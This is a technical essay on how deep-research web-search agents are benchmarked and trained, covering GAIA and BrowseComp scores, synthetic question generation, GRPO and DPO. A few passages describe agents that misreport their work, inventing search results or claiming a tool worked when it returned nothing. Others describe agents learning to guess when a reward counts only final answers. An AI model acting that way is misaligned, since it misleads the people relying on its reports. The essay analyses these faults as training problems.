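A fairer test needs benchmarks with scores from before deep research. OpenAI reported results on two, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, in its February 2025 announcement. GAIA has real-world questions at three levels of difficulty, which may require an AI assistant to browse, read files or interpret images. Humanity's Last Exam has more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects.

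GAIA is the better comparison, because it had a public leaderboard and the systems on it also used tools. OpenAI gave these results:

| GAIA | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 67.92% | 67.44% | 42.31% | 63.64% |
| Deep research, one attempt | 74.29% | 69.06% | 47.6% | 67.36% |
| Deep research, consensus of 64 attempts | 78.66% | 73.21% | 58.03% | 72.57% |

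On a single attempt, deep research beat the previous best average on GAIA by 3.7 points. The previous best scores on the three levels correspond exactly to 36 of 53, 58 of 86 and 11 of 26 questions, and the levels in GAIA's public validation set have 53, 86 and 26 questions. On that set, the lead is about six questions out of 165. With so few questions, the sampling error on either average is also about 3.7 points, so a different set of similar questions could have produced a tie.

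When GAIA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 with plug-ins answered about 15% of its questions. The best score then rose by about 3.5 points a month until deep research launched. The agent's lead equals roughly one month of progress at that rate, so it is not a discontinuity.

The consensus score, which takes the most common of 64 answers, is almost nine points above the previous best. But nothing in OpenAI's table indicates that the previous leader also had 64 attempts.

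On Humanity's Last Exam there does seem to be a jump. Deep research scored 26.6%, twice as much as the next best model in OpenAI's table:

| Model | Score | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | no |
| o1 | 9.1% | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4% (text questions only) | no |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.0% (text questions only) | no |
| Deep research | 26.6% | browsing and Python |

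The exam was only weeks old, so this trend also has to be based on older models' scores, plotted by release date. Extending the log-odds line from GPT-4o in May 2024 through o1 in December gives about 12% for early February 2025. o3-mini, the best model without tools, came out two days before deep research and scored 13.0%, close to that estimate. Deep research reached its score a little over six months earlier than the line predicted.

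As the last column of the table shows, only deep research had a browser and could run code, so its lead combines the effects of tools, search training and a stronger reasoning model. OpenAI published no score for deep research without tools on this exam, but it reported that the largest gains over o1 were in chemistry, in the humanities and social sciences, and in mathematics. Web search should help least with mathematics, where most answers have to be worked out rather than looked up. The gain there probably came more from Python or from the reasoning of the early o3 model inside the agent than from search.

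Deep research led by about one month on GAIA, where the earlier leader also had tools, and by about six months on Humanity's Last Exam, where the earlier models had no tools. Much of the apparent jump may therefore come from giving a strong reasoning model tools for the first time in a published comparison.

The GAIA results don't rule out a discontinuity in persistent web search alone. Many GAIA questions test other skills, such as reading a spreadsheet or a picture, so an agent that was much better at persistent search could score only slightly higher on GAIA. The previous leader's developers may also have tuned its harness for GAIA. But a general leap in what AI agents could do should have appeared in the GAIA scores, and it did not.

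### Scores near the ceiling

By September 2026, BrowseComp scores had little room for another jump. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, missing about 108 questions, so a perfect successor could gain only 8.5 points. That is less than a fifth of the difference between deep research and GPT-4o with browsing.

Small differences near the top are also hard to distinguish from noise. Astra scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about 14 questions. Treating the questions as a random sample gives a sampling error of about 0.8 points on each score and about 1.1 points on the difference between two independent scores. Testing both models on the same questions reduces the error on the difference. However, each score is the model's best at any effort setting, and picking the highest of several scores tends to select one raised by chance. Leaked answers add to the uncertainty. When Anthropic rechecked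 the multi-agent score of Claude Opus 4.6, it flagged 11 unintended solutions, or 0.9% of the benchmark.

Faulty reference answers can also make progress look smaller than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 9.6% of BrowseComp's questions and Astra missed 8.5%, a reduction of about a tenth. Suppose that 5% of the questions have a wrong or ambiguous reference answer, so that a correct search gets no credit. Both models would miss those questions, and on the rest Sol would have missed 4.8% and Astra 3.7%, a reduction of nearly a quarter. The true share of faulty questions is unknown, so nobody can tell from the scores alone how much better Astra is at searching.

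At this level, developers can learn more from how many tokens an answer takes and how much it costs. Steel.dev notes that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scored 86.9% with 4.9 times fewer tokens than Opus 4.6. Accuracy rose only about three points, but the reduction in tokens is substantial. For Opus 5, Anthropic plots accuracy against the average cost of a question, which can show progress after the top score has stopped rising.

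The leveling off of BrowseComp scores at the end of the series is therefore no evidence that training on search tasks had stopped working by 2026, or that the models had stopped improving. On AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks in the same announcement, OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra and 18.1% for Sol. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Astra scores 57.9% and Sol 37.3%. Both tests still had far more room for improvement than BrowseComp.

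## How reinforcement learning trains a search agent

OpenAI has published little about how it trained deep research beyond the outline in its announcement and system card, so the details must come from more open developers. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), by the Tongyi DeepResearch Team at Alibaba, is one of the fullest accounts. The team's agent has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. It averaged 43.4% on BrowseComp over three runs, well ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. An agent can therefore get fairly close to deep research's score without a very large base model, though OpenAI may have trained its agent quite differently.

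### The loop in formal terms

The Tongyi agent works in rounds, an arrangement developers call ReAct. In each round it writes a thought, in which it reviews what it has found and plans what to do next. It then takes an action, such as searching, visiting a page or running Python code. Whatever the tool returns, called an observation, joins the agent's context for the next round. The agent has no separate planning program. Its last action is to give its answer.

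Let τₜ, aₜ and oₜ be the thought, action and observation in round t. An attempt that ends in round n is a trajectory,

H = (τ₀, a₀, o₀, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₙ, aₙ),

where aₙ is the final answer. The policy, π, is the probability distribution from which the agent draws its next thought and action, given the question and everything that has happened so far:

τₜ, aₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ₋₁).

Here the policy is the language model. Given the invented question about *The Tin Orchard*, for example, it might start with the composer 60% of the time, flooded towns 30% of the time, and something else 10% of the time. Training changes these probabilities.

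The probability of a whole trajectory is the product

P(H) = ∏ₜ π(τₜ, aₜ | Hₜ₋₁) · P(oₜ | Hₜ₋₁, aₜ),

without an observation in the last round. The first factor depends on the model's parameters, and the second depends on the search engine and the web. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and when one differentiates that sum with respect to the parameters, the terms for the web drop out. Developers can therefore train an agent on a search engine without knowing anything about how it works inside. They only need to record what the agent did and whether it succeeded.

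### Questions built from linked entities

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of hard questions whose answers a program can check. The Tongyi team considers it too slow and expensive to have people write them, so it generates them automatically. Its software searches the web and builds a knowledge graph, which records entities such as people, places and books and the relations between them. It then samples a small connected piece of the graph and generates a question and answer from it.

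For *The Tin Orchard*, that piece would connect the novel to its author, its town and its film, and the film to its composer. A first draft of the question might name the author and the town, and a single search would answer it. The software therefore makes the question vaguer. It could replace the author's name with "someone who once worked as a ship's radio operator" and the town's with "a town that now lies under a reservoir". The agent then has to work out each name that was removed. One training question the team published describes a mounted infantry unit only through its commander, a mineral discovery, a commemorative coin and a war, and asks which regiment it later changed places with.

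The shape of the graph also matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe another agent from the same laboratory in *WebSailor-V2*. They point out that a graph that grows outward from one entity is mostly a tree, whereas real facts often connect in loops, so they add links between existing nodes. If the composer in the invented example had played for the drowned town's football club, two routes would connect the town and the film, and an agent could use one to check the other.

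Automatic questions have the same weakness as BrowseComp's human-written ones, which is that a second answer may fit all the clues. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, a more recent open recipe, state the requirement formally. If Cᵢ is the set of candidates that fit clue i, and t is the intended target, they want

|Cᵢ| ≥ k for every clue i, and C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₘ = {t}.

Each clue alone must match at least k candidates, but all the clues together must match only one. To check a question, one model looks for a different entity that fits the clues, and another must reach the intended answer from scratch. If a test agent solves the question in only a few tool calls, the software weakens the clues that were easiest to search and reruns the checks.

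Both Alibaba papers conclude that good data and a stable training environment matter more than the choice of learning algorithm. For WebSailor-V2, Li and colleagues tried training on the BrowseComp test questions and got substantially worse results than with synthetic questions. They suspect that the human-written questions are too few and too irregular for a model to learn a general pattern. If so, a developer who wants a high score would gain more from training on thousands of questions in the style of BrowseComp than from training on the benchmark itself.

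### Pretraining on agent data, then imitation

Tongyi DeepResearch started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, one of Alibaba's base models. Ordinary pretraining text contains few examples of people doing long searches, so a model that goes straight from pretraining to agent training has to learn the basic behaviour and how to do it well at the same time. The Tongyi team argues that these two aims can conflict, so it added a stage of further pretraining, which it calls agentic mid-training.

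In this stage the model still learns by predicting the next token, but mostly on synthetic records of agent behaviour. These show how to break a question into parts, choose a first action, draw conclusions from messy search results and choose among possible next steps. Many of the records are easy to make, because a model can write a plan without carrying it out. The team trained first on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then up to 128,000, and mixed in some ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities.

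*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes AgentFounder-30B, an agent trained with this kind of pretraining and then fine-tuning. It scored 39.9% on BrowseComp, within four points of Tongyi DeepResearch. The two agents may differ in several ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one stage. But the result complicates the popular claim, which contrasts agentic RL with base-model scale, because further pretraining on agent data is neither and may account for a good part of the score.

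Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The Tongyi team had strong open-source models attempt the synthetic questions, discarded the poor trajectories and trained its own model to reproduce the rest. SFT maximises

Σₜ log π(τₜ, aₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

over the recorded trajectories, which means making each recorded thought and action more likely in the situation where it occurred. More than 20% of the examples were longer than 32,000 tokens and involved more than ten tool calls. After this stage the model should call its tools in the right format, keep a long search going and solve some of the questions.

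SFT is limited because the recordings show only what another agent did in the situations it met, and they leave out the poor attempts. The model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and the team warns that imitation alone tends to produce "mimicry without exploration".

SFT also passes on skills from other models. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with only four billion parameters, which imitated trajectories from Tongyi DeepResearch. When a small agent does well after such training, its performance is partly due to the larger agent it copied, including any reinforcement learning used to train that agent.

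### Group-relative policy optimisation

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts each question several times with its tools. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The Tongyi team gives no extra reward for correct formatting, because the model has already learned the format from supervised fine-tuning.

The training procedure then sets how strongly to reinforce each attempt. A correct answer should be reinforced less if the model nearly always solves the question, so the procedure compares the reward with a baseline, which is the reward expected for that question. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does not need this predictor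 because it compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question.

For G attempts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Every token that the model wrote in attempt i gets this same advantage. Training then maximises

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σⱼ { min( ρᵢⱼAᵢ, clip(ρᵢⱼ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢⱼ } ],

where

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and E is an average over questions and groups of attempts,
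- Lᵢ is the number of tokens in attempt i,
- ρᵢⱼ is the probability that the updated model gives to token j of attempt i, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it,
- clip limits this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε,
- Dᵢⱼ measures how far the updated model has moved from a fixed reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving.

The update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping prevents one lucky group of attempts from changing the model too much. With ε at 0.2, for instance, the training objective gives no extra reward for making a token in a good attempt more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or a token in a bad attempt less than 0.8 times as likely.

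Suppose that the model makes eight attempts at the question about *The Tin Orchard* and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are

- correct attempts: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73,
- wrong attempts: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The update therefore reinforces each correct attempt three times as strongly as it discourages each wrong one. If seven of the eight attempts had been correct, each correct one would get +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65.

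*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving larger advantages to questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is small for those questions. The Tongyi team leaves out the division. Without it, correct attempts in the example get +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25. The team also compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts, which in a group of eight multiplies every advantage by 8/7, to about +0.86 and −0.29.

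The team also changed how the objective averages over tokens, and this change matters more for long searches. The original objective averages within each attempt first, so a token in a 60,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 6,000-token attempt. The Tongyi version averages over all the tokens in the group at once, so a good decision in a long search counts as much as one in a short search.

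The team also trains strictly on-policy, using attempts from the latest version of the model for every update. The ratio ρ then stays at 1 and the clipping has no effect. Qu and colleagues compared this with using each batch of attempts for several updates. The reward rose sooner when they reused batches but later fell, while on-policy training kept improving. On GAIA, on-policy training scored 68.9% and reusing batches scored 66.8%. The difference is only about two questions on the text-only set of 103, so the reward curves are better evidence.

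Context management can split a long attempt into several pieces. Pang and colleagues give all the pieces the same advantage and weight them by length, so that splitting an attempt doesn't increase its influence on training.

### When a group gives no signal

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. In either case the model has done the work of eight searches and learned nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

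1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of eight that give a signal | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 204 |
| 2% | 14.9% | 54 |
| 5% | 33.7% | 24 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 14 |
| 25% | 90.0% | 9 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 |
| 90% | 57.0% | 14 |

At a success rate of 0.5%, 0.995⁸ ≈ 96% of groups contain no success at all. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time gets more than 20 times as many useful groups from the same number of attempts. (The table assumes that all questions are equally hard for the model. If it averaged 0.5% because it always solved one question in 200 and never solved the others, it would get no signal from any of them.)

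The starting model therefore matters a great deal, because better pretraining and SFT raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins, and so determine how much there is to learn from. GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9% on BrowseComp. A model with that chance of success on every training question would have no successful attempts in about 86% of its groups.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by choosing easier questions. The Tongyi team had its fine-tuned model try each question several times, and removed questions it always failed or always solved. During training, a separate process looked for questions that had been too hard but were now within the model's reach, and the team swapped these in for questions that had become too easy. Qu and colleagues kept only questions that their model solved one to seven times out of eight. When their agent stopped improving, they moved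 it to a harder set and it began to improve again.

A model that scores near zero on BrowseComp can still learn from reinforcement learning if it sometimes solves simpler search tasks and the skills carry over to BrowseComp. But the same training could add 30 points to one model's score and almost nothing to another's. Because the gain from training depends on the base model, it is hard to separate how much each contributes to a score.

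### What a reward for the right answer encourages

The reward depends only on the final answer, not on how the agent searched. It can still improve the agent's search habits, because good habits occur more often in successful attempts.

Suppose that an agent backtracks from a dead end and tries another clue in half of its attempts. It succeeds in 40% of those attempts but in only 10% of the attempts in which it carries on, so its overall success rate is 25%. In the version of GRPO without the division, the attempts with backtracking have an average advantage of about 0.40 − 0.25 = +0.15, and the others about −0.15. Over thousands of groups, training makes backtracking more common. A habit that doesn't affect success, such as starting queries with a capital letter, has an average advantage of about zero. Any one group will reinforce some useless habits by chance, which is one reason training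 takes so many attempts.

Persistence can develop in the same way. Qu and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, their agent came to open more pages per attempt, send more queries at once and write more separate thoughts. The same trends appeared on GAIA questions outside the training set. In one BrowseComp attempt shown in the paper, the trained agent took 140 steps. It ruled out more than 20 candidates using the common clues, then switched to the rarest clue and found the answer. A single attempt can't show where that behaviour came from, but the trends during training suggest that reinforcement learning contributed to it.

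Reinforcement learning encourages longer searches only when the agent has enough room to finish them. The Tongyi team trained three versions of its model, with context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, on questions selected to suit the largest limit. The average length of an attempt rose in the 64,000-token version, stayed level in the 48,000-token version and fell in the 32,000-token version. The smallest version probably got no reward for long searches because it ran out of room before finishing them, so it learned to do shorter ones.

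An agent can also learn to check its answers, but only to the extent that checking changes them. A good check can add many correct answers if the agent is right 60% of the time before checking, but even a perfect check adds only two percentage points if it is already right 98% of the time. The agent gets no extra reward for finding a better source for an answer that was already correct.

The same reward can encourage guessing. Suppose the agent is close to the length limit for an attempt and has an answer with a 10% chance of being right. If training counts an unfinished attempt as a failure, guessing gives an average reward of 0.1 and not answering gives none, so the agent learns to always give an answer. Zhou and colleagues used this rule in a test of online training, counting any attempt longer than ten minutes as a failure.

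The Tongyi team instead excludes some failed attempts from the calculation, including those that reach the length limit without an answer, because training on all failures made the model unstable. Excluding unfinished attempts may also discourage guessing. In a group with an average reward of 0.25, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an average advantage of −0.15, while an excluded attempt has no effect.

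A strong model can also guess early in an attempt. It generates candidate answers that fit some of the clues and, as Pang and colleagues note, searches only to verify them. This earns full reward when the guess is correct.

An agent can also reach a correct answer through faulty work. Before using trajectories for SFT, Zhou and colleagues had a language model check those with correct answers for hidden faults, such as inventing search results, claiming that a tool had worked when it had returned nothing, and sticking to an assumption after finding evidence against it. Rewarding only the final answer would reinforce all of these faults.

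*DeepSeekMath* describes an alternative called process supervision, in which a second model scores each step of an attempt. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after that token. This gives more precise feedback, but in a web search a person or model must judge whether a query that found nothing was still reasonable to try, which is much harder than checking whether two names match.

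### Training on the live web

Training an agent on the live web is difficult because pages change, search services limit requests, and the same query can return different results an hour later. This is a particular problem for GRPO, which compares attempts at the same question. If the agent makes identical decisions in two attempts but the search service fails during one of them, training reinforces those decisions in one attempt and discourages them in the other.

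The Tongyi team placed a layer of software between the agent and its tools that stores earlier results, retries failed requests and switches to a backup service when necessary. The team also built an offline environment from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, where it could test changes to the algorithm quickly and cheaply. The reward rose there much as it did on the real web, which the team used for the final training.

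Zhou and colleagues measured the cost of online training. They used GRPO, with groups of eight attempts, to train an eight-billion-parameter model on 64 Nvidia H20 chips after it had gone through supervised fine-tuning. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, so the run lasted about 17 to 25 hours. At an assumed price of one dollar per chip per hour, the chips would have cost $1,070 to $1,600, several times as much as the searches.

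But 50 steps is a short run, and fees grow with the number of attempts and the length of each search:

| Training run | Search and browsing fees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps | about $350 | searches during the run |
| ASearcher | more than $360 | estimate, 3.5 searches per attempt |
| WebExplorer | more than $2,918 | estimate, 15 searches per attempt |
| DeepDive | more than $4,300 | estimate, 15 searches per attempt |
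| LiteResearcher, over 700 steps | $59,000 to $243,000 if online | 73.2 million searches and page visits |

Zhou and colleagues also estimated the costs for the other three agents, assuming a price of $1 per 1,000 searches. These estimates cover only the main training run, so the full cost, including trial runs and failed experiments, was probably much higher.

Qu and colleagues avoided the fees in the last row by training LiteResearcher on a local collection of about 32 million web pages with its own search engine. A search took about 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds online, and opening a page took 0.17 seconds instead of 7.9. They deleted the page behind each question from the collection, so the agent had to find the facts elsewhere. The collection was still easier to search than the real web in one respect, because they had gathered pages related to each training question in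 advance.

Zhou and colleagues argue that online training costs so much that only well-funded companies can run large experiments. The cost probably also means that few developers repeat a training run to see how much the result varies by chance.

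## Training experiments that isolate the reinforcement-learning step

The most direct way to measure what reinforcement learning (RL) adds is to test a model on BrowseComp just before and just after the RL stage of its training, with the same tools and limits. OpenAI has not published before-and-after scores for deep research, but several developers of open search agents have published them for their own models.

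The five agents below first imitated recorded searches (SFT) and then went through RL. Li and colleagues give both scores for WebSailor-V2, and Qu and colleagues do the same for LiteResearcher. Tang and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba, trained DeepMiner. *WebLeaper* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes another Alibaba agent, trained to collect many facts in few steps. Zhou and colleagues restate two scores for DeepDive-9B, the smaller version of DeepDive.

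| Agent | After SFT | After RL | Gain in points | Gain in questions | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMiner-32B | 21.2% | 33.5% | 12.3 | about 156 of 1,266 | Tang and colleagues |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | 24.4% | 35.3% | 10.9 | about 138 of 1,266 | Li and colleagues |
| LiteResearcher-4B | 9.5% | 20.3% | 10.8 | about 43 of 400 | Qu and colleagues |
| WebLeaper-30B | 37.8% | 38.8% | 1.0 | about 13 of 1,266 | Tao and colleagues |
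| DeepDive-9B | 5.6% | 6.3% | 0.7 | about 9 of 1,266 | Zhou and colleagues |

Three agents gained 11 or 12 points and two gained about one. The three large gains are four to seven times the sampling error on the difference between two independent scores, so the choice of questions can't explain them. The two small gains are within that error, and DeepDive-9B's score on BrowseComp-ZH, a similar test in Chinese, fell from 15.7% to 15.1%. These comparisons don't account for random variation between training runs, because each pair of scores seems to come from a single run.

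The main results table in the LiteResearcher paper lists 27.5% for BrowseComp, but for that score the harness shortened each earlier step to one sentence whenever the context reached 64,000 tokens. The SFT version scored 9.5% without this form of memory, so comparing the two scores would credit RL with 18 points, 7.2 of which come from the change of harness. Both of LiteResearcher's scores in the table above come from tests with a context of 128,000 tokens and no memory. The paper also claims that LiteResearcher beats AgentCPM-Explore, a rival of the same size, on all eight benchmarks, but the rival scored 24.1% on BrowseComp, which LiteResearcher beats only with the memory.

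Qu and colleagues also tested their model before SFT, when it scored 1.8%. Imitation therefore added 7.7 points and RL another 10.8. RL added more than imitation on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, and less on the other six benchmarks. On GAIA, for example, imitation added 27.4 points and RL 15.7. Qu and colleagues conclude that RL was the main driver of their results, but this is true only for BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. The difference is likely because the recorded searches averaged only 8.7 turns, while a BrowseComp question often takes more than 20 pages, so the model could learn from the recordings how to search but little about how to sustain a long search.

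### How the teams trained their agents

| Agent | Starting model | Recorded searches for SFT | Who made the recordings | RL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMiner | Qwen3-32B | about 3,000 | "powerful language models", unnamed | about 4,000 questions, 32 per step |
| WebSailor-V2 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | – | open-source models, unnamed | 128 per step |
| LiteResearcher | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 68,231 | Tongyi DeepResearch | over 700 steps, 128 questions per step |
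| WebLeaper | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking in its standard set-up | Tongyi DeepResearch's data plus its own | an open-source model, unnamed, for its own part | 135 steps |
| DeepDive-9B | nine billion parameters | 858 | – | – |
| OffSeeker | Qwen3-8B | about 33,000 | proprietary models, unnamed | none online |

The Qwen3 models already write out long reasoning before they answer, so even LiteResearcher's 1.8% score is not from a base model in the strict sense. This makes the experiments more useful for understanding deep research, because they measure what search training adds to a model that can already reason, a measurement OpenAI's launch scores don't include.

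The harnesses are simple and fairly similar. All the agents can search and open pages. WebSailor-V2 can also use Google Scholar and run Python code, and DeepMiner can look for a word within a page. WebSailor-V2 gets up to 100 rounds and 128,000 tokens per question. DeepMiner also gets 100 turns at test time but had only 60 turns and 40,000 tokens in training.

### Why some agents gained more than others

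One plausible explanation for DeepDive-9B's small gain is that it started weak, with only 858 recorded searches to imitate. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on different amounts of their own data, its BrowseComp-ZH score rose steadily with the number of recordings. With 2,000, it reached 19.7%, four points above DeepDive-9B's score after SFT. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

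But a low BrowseComp score alone does not prevent a model from learning. LiteResearcher scored 9.5% before RL and gained almost 11 points. Its average reward on the training questions started at about 0.42, because Qu and colleagues chose questions that it could sometimes answer. DeepMiner's reward started at about 0.45. With starting rewards this high, most groups of attempts probably gave RL something to learn from.

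The difficulty of the training questions also matters. Tang and colleagues discarded any question that a search engine could answer directly or that a reasoning model could answer without tools. To test whether this helped, they repeated the SFT stage with searches for answers to HotpotQA questions, an older set that requires about two Wikipedia pages per question. That model scored 15.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 21.2% for the one trained on their own questions. They didn't repeat the RL stage, so the comparison doesn't show whether hard questions also make RL more effective.

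LiteResearcher's results suggest that RL training questions don't need to resemble BrowseComp's. In its first RL stage, 73% of the questions were generated to ask for a single fact. A model trained only on more elaborate questions scored 58.7% on GAIA, compared with 66.8% for one trained on the mixture. Matching questions to the model's current level may matter more than making them as hard as possible.

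DeepMiner gained slightly more than LiteResearcher, probably with far fewer training attempts, which suggests that the length of training does not by itself explain the size of the gains. LiteResearcher trained for 700 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight attempts per question, for a total of about 717,000 attempts. A single pass through DeepMiner's questions would take 125 steps and 32,000 attempts, though it may have made several passes.

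WebLeaper's run ended after 135 steps, while the reward was still rising, because the team had used up its access to the web. Its reward was also unusual. WebLeaper's own questions ask for long lists of entities, and on about 500 of these questions Tao and colleagues gave partial credit based on how many required entities the agent found and how many of its entities were correct. The largest gain was on WideSearch, a benchmark that also asks for such lists, where one accuracy measure rose from 23.0 to 31.0. GAIA scores rose by 3.3 points and BrowseComp scores by only 1.0. WebLeaper was also the strongest of the five before RL, but a model of its size could score higher. Tongyi DeepResearch, which also has 30 billion parameters and whose data WebLeaper borrowed, scored 43.4% on BrowseComp.

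The context limit can matter more than the RL. Li and colleagues found that the finished WebSailor-V2 scored only about 16% when they cut its context to 32,000 tokens, while the version without RL scored 24.4% with the full 128,000. An agent that runs out of context benefits little from persistence, so an experiment with a short context would probably have found a much smaller gain from RL.

DeepMiner avoids this problem by removing old search results. When five have accumulated, the harness replaces the oldest ones with a short note but keeps everything the model wrote. Tang and colleagues used the same rule in training, so the model learned to work with a context that changes this way. DeepMiner's score rose steadily with the number of tool calls allowed, up to the limit of 100.

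Noise in the training environment may be another factor. Qu and colleagues report that AgentCPM-Explore, trained on the live web, gained only 3.8 points on GAIA from RL, which its developers blamed largely on unstable web services. WebSailor-V2 also did its final training on the live web, but it used caching and retry software like Tongyi DeepResearch's and gained 8.1 points on GAIA.

### The case for training without online RL

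Zhou and colleagues argue in the OffSeeker paper that a good search agent doesn't need online RL, in which the model keeps making new searches as it learns. They instead used software to generate 66,000 questions and had proprietary models search the web for the answers. About 33,000 of the recorded searches passed checks for correctness and quality. An eight-billion-parameter model trained to imitate these searches scored 10.6% on BrowseComp.

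The next stage used the model's own attempts, collected only once. The fine-tuned model tried each task several times, and a stronger language model rated the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Zhou and colleagues paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, dropped pairs with tied ratings, and kept about 21,000 pairs.

They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an attempt T, let

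Δ(T) = log π(T) − log π₀(T),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. Δ(T) is positive if training has made the attempt more likely. For a better attempt T⁺ and a worse one T⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[Δ(T⁺) − Δ(T⁻)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β sets the strength of the preference. At the start both Δs are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the model shifts probability from the worse attempt to the better one. GRPO also compares attempts at the same question, but it needs a new set of attempts as the model changes. DPO can reuse the stored pairs, so the model doesn't search at all during this stage.

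DPO raised the BrowseComp score from 10.6% to 12.8%, or by about 28 questions. The score also rose on the other five benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 3.9 points. Zhou and colleagues compare the result with agents that did have online RL:

| Agent | Parameters | Online RL | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, SFT only | 8 billion | no | 10.6% | 24.2% |
| OffSeeker, with DPO | 8 billion | no | 12.8% | 26.6% |
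| ASearcher-Web | 32 billion | yes | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| WebSailor-32B | 32 billion | yes | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| WebSailor-72B | 72 billion | yes | 12.0% | 30.1% |
| WebExplorer-8B | 8 billion | yes | 14.6% | 31.8% |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | 30 billion | yes | 35.3% | 44.1% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30 billion | yes | 43.4% | 46.7% |

OffSeeker matches or beats some much larger agents. Online RL doesn't guarantee a good score, and good recordings can make up for its absence in comparisons with agents from mid-2025. But WebExplorer, which is the same size and had online RL, did better on both tests, and the best 30-billion-parameter agents scored about three times as high on BrowseComp. These agents also differ in their starting models and data, so we can't tell from the table what OffSeeker would have gained from online RL.

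Zhou and colleagues could have tested this directly, since they trained an already fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model with GRPO, but they stopped after 50 steps and used the trial mainly to measure its cost. LiteResearcher's training ran for 14 times as many steps.

DPO's gain may also have been small because its training pairs were limited to 48,000 tokens, although OffSeeker could use 128,000 when answering. On BrowseComp-ZH, OffSeeker scored only about a third as high with 32,000 tokens as with 128,000. Many of its successes therefore need long searches, and DPO could teach it little about the longest ones.

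The method also has search costs. Zhou and colleagues count only the fees during training, which are zero, but someone has to record the searches first. In a sample of their questions, an attempt took 11.2 tool calls on average. At that rate the 33,000 recordings contain about 370,000 calls, which would cost up to $370 at one dollar per thousand, about as much as the 50-step GRPO trial. The method saves money because other developers can reuse the recordings at no further cost.

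Other results are stronger evidence for imitation than OffSeeker's. WebLeaper scored 37.8% after SFT alone, more than WebSailor-V2 or DeepMiner scored after RL. AgentFounder-30B reached 39.9% with further pretraining on agent data and then fine-tuning. Before RL, WebSailor-V2 scored twice as high as the first WebSailor did after RL, with fewer than half the parameters.

Better data can also produce larger gains than RL did in any of the five experiments. WebLeaper scored 23.0% in its standard set-up, in which the team mixed its own data with 5,000 examples from WebSailor-V2. When they added their data to the much larger Tongyi DeepResearch collection instead, the SFT score was 37.8%. That difference of 14.8 points exceeds DeepMiner's 12.3. (Some of it may be due to other changes, if the second run also started from a different version of the model.)

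### Imitating agents that learned by RL

One reply is that imitation works only because of RL done elsewhere. If the agent that made the recordings was itself trained by RL to search, the gains in the first table understate RL's contribution.

LiteResearcher is the clearest example, because all of its recordings came from Tongyi DeepResearch, which had been through agentic RL. WebLeaper is a similar but less direct example, because it shared Tongyi DeepResearch's training data and did not copy the finished agent. OffSeeker, DeepMiner and WebSailor-V2 don't name their teacher models. These teachers were strong models from 2025 or later that could already use tools, and it would be surprising if none of them had been through RL, but nobody can check how much search training they had without knowing their names.

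The reply therefore weakens the claim that RL is unnecessary for the field as a whole. A developer may be able to skip online RL, but perhaps only because another developer has already done it. The reply weakens OffSeeker's practical advice less, since a small laboratory can use the recordings regardless of where the skill came from.

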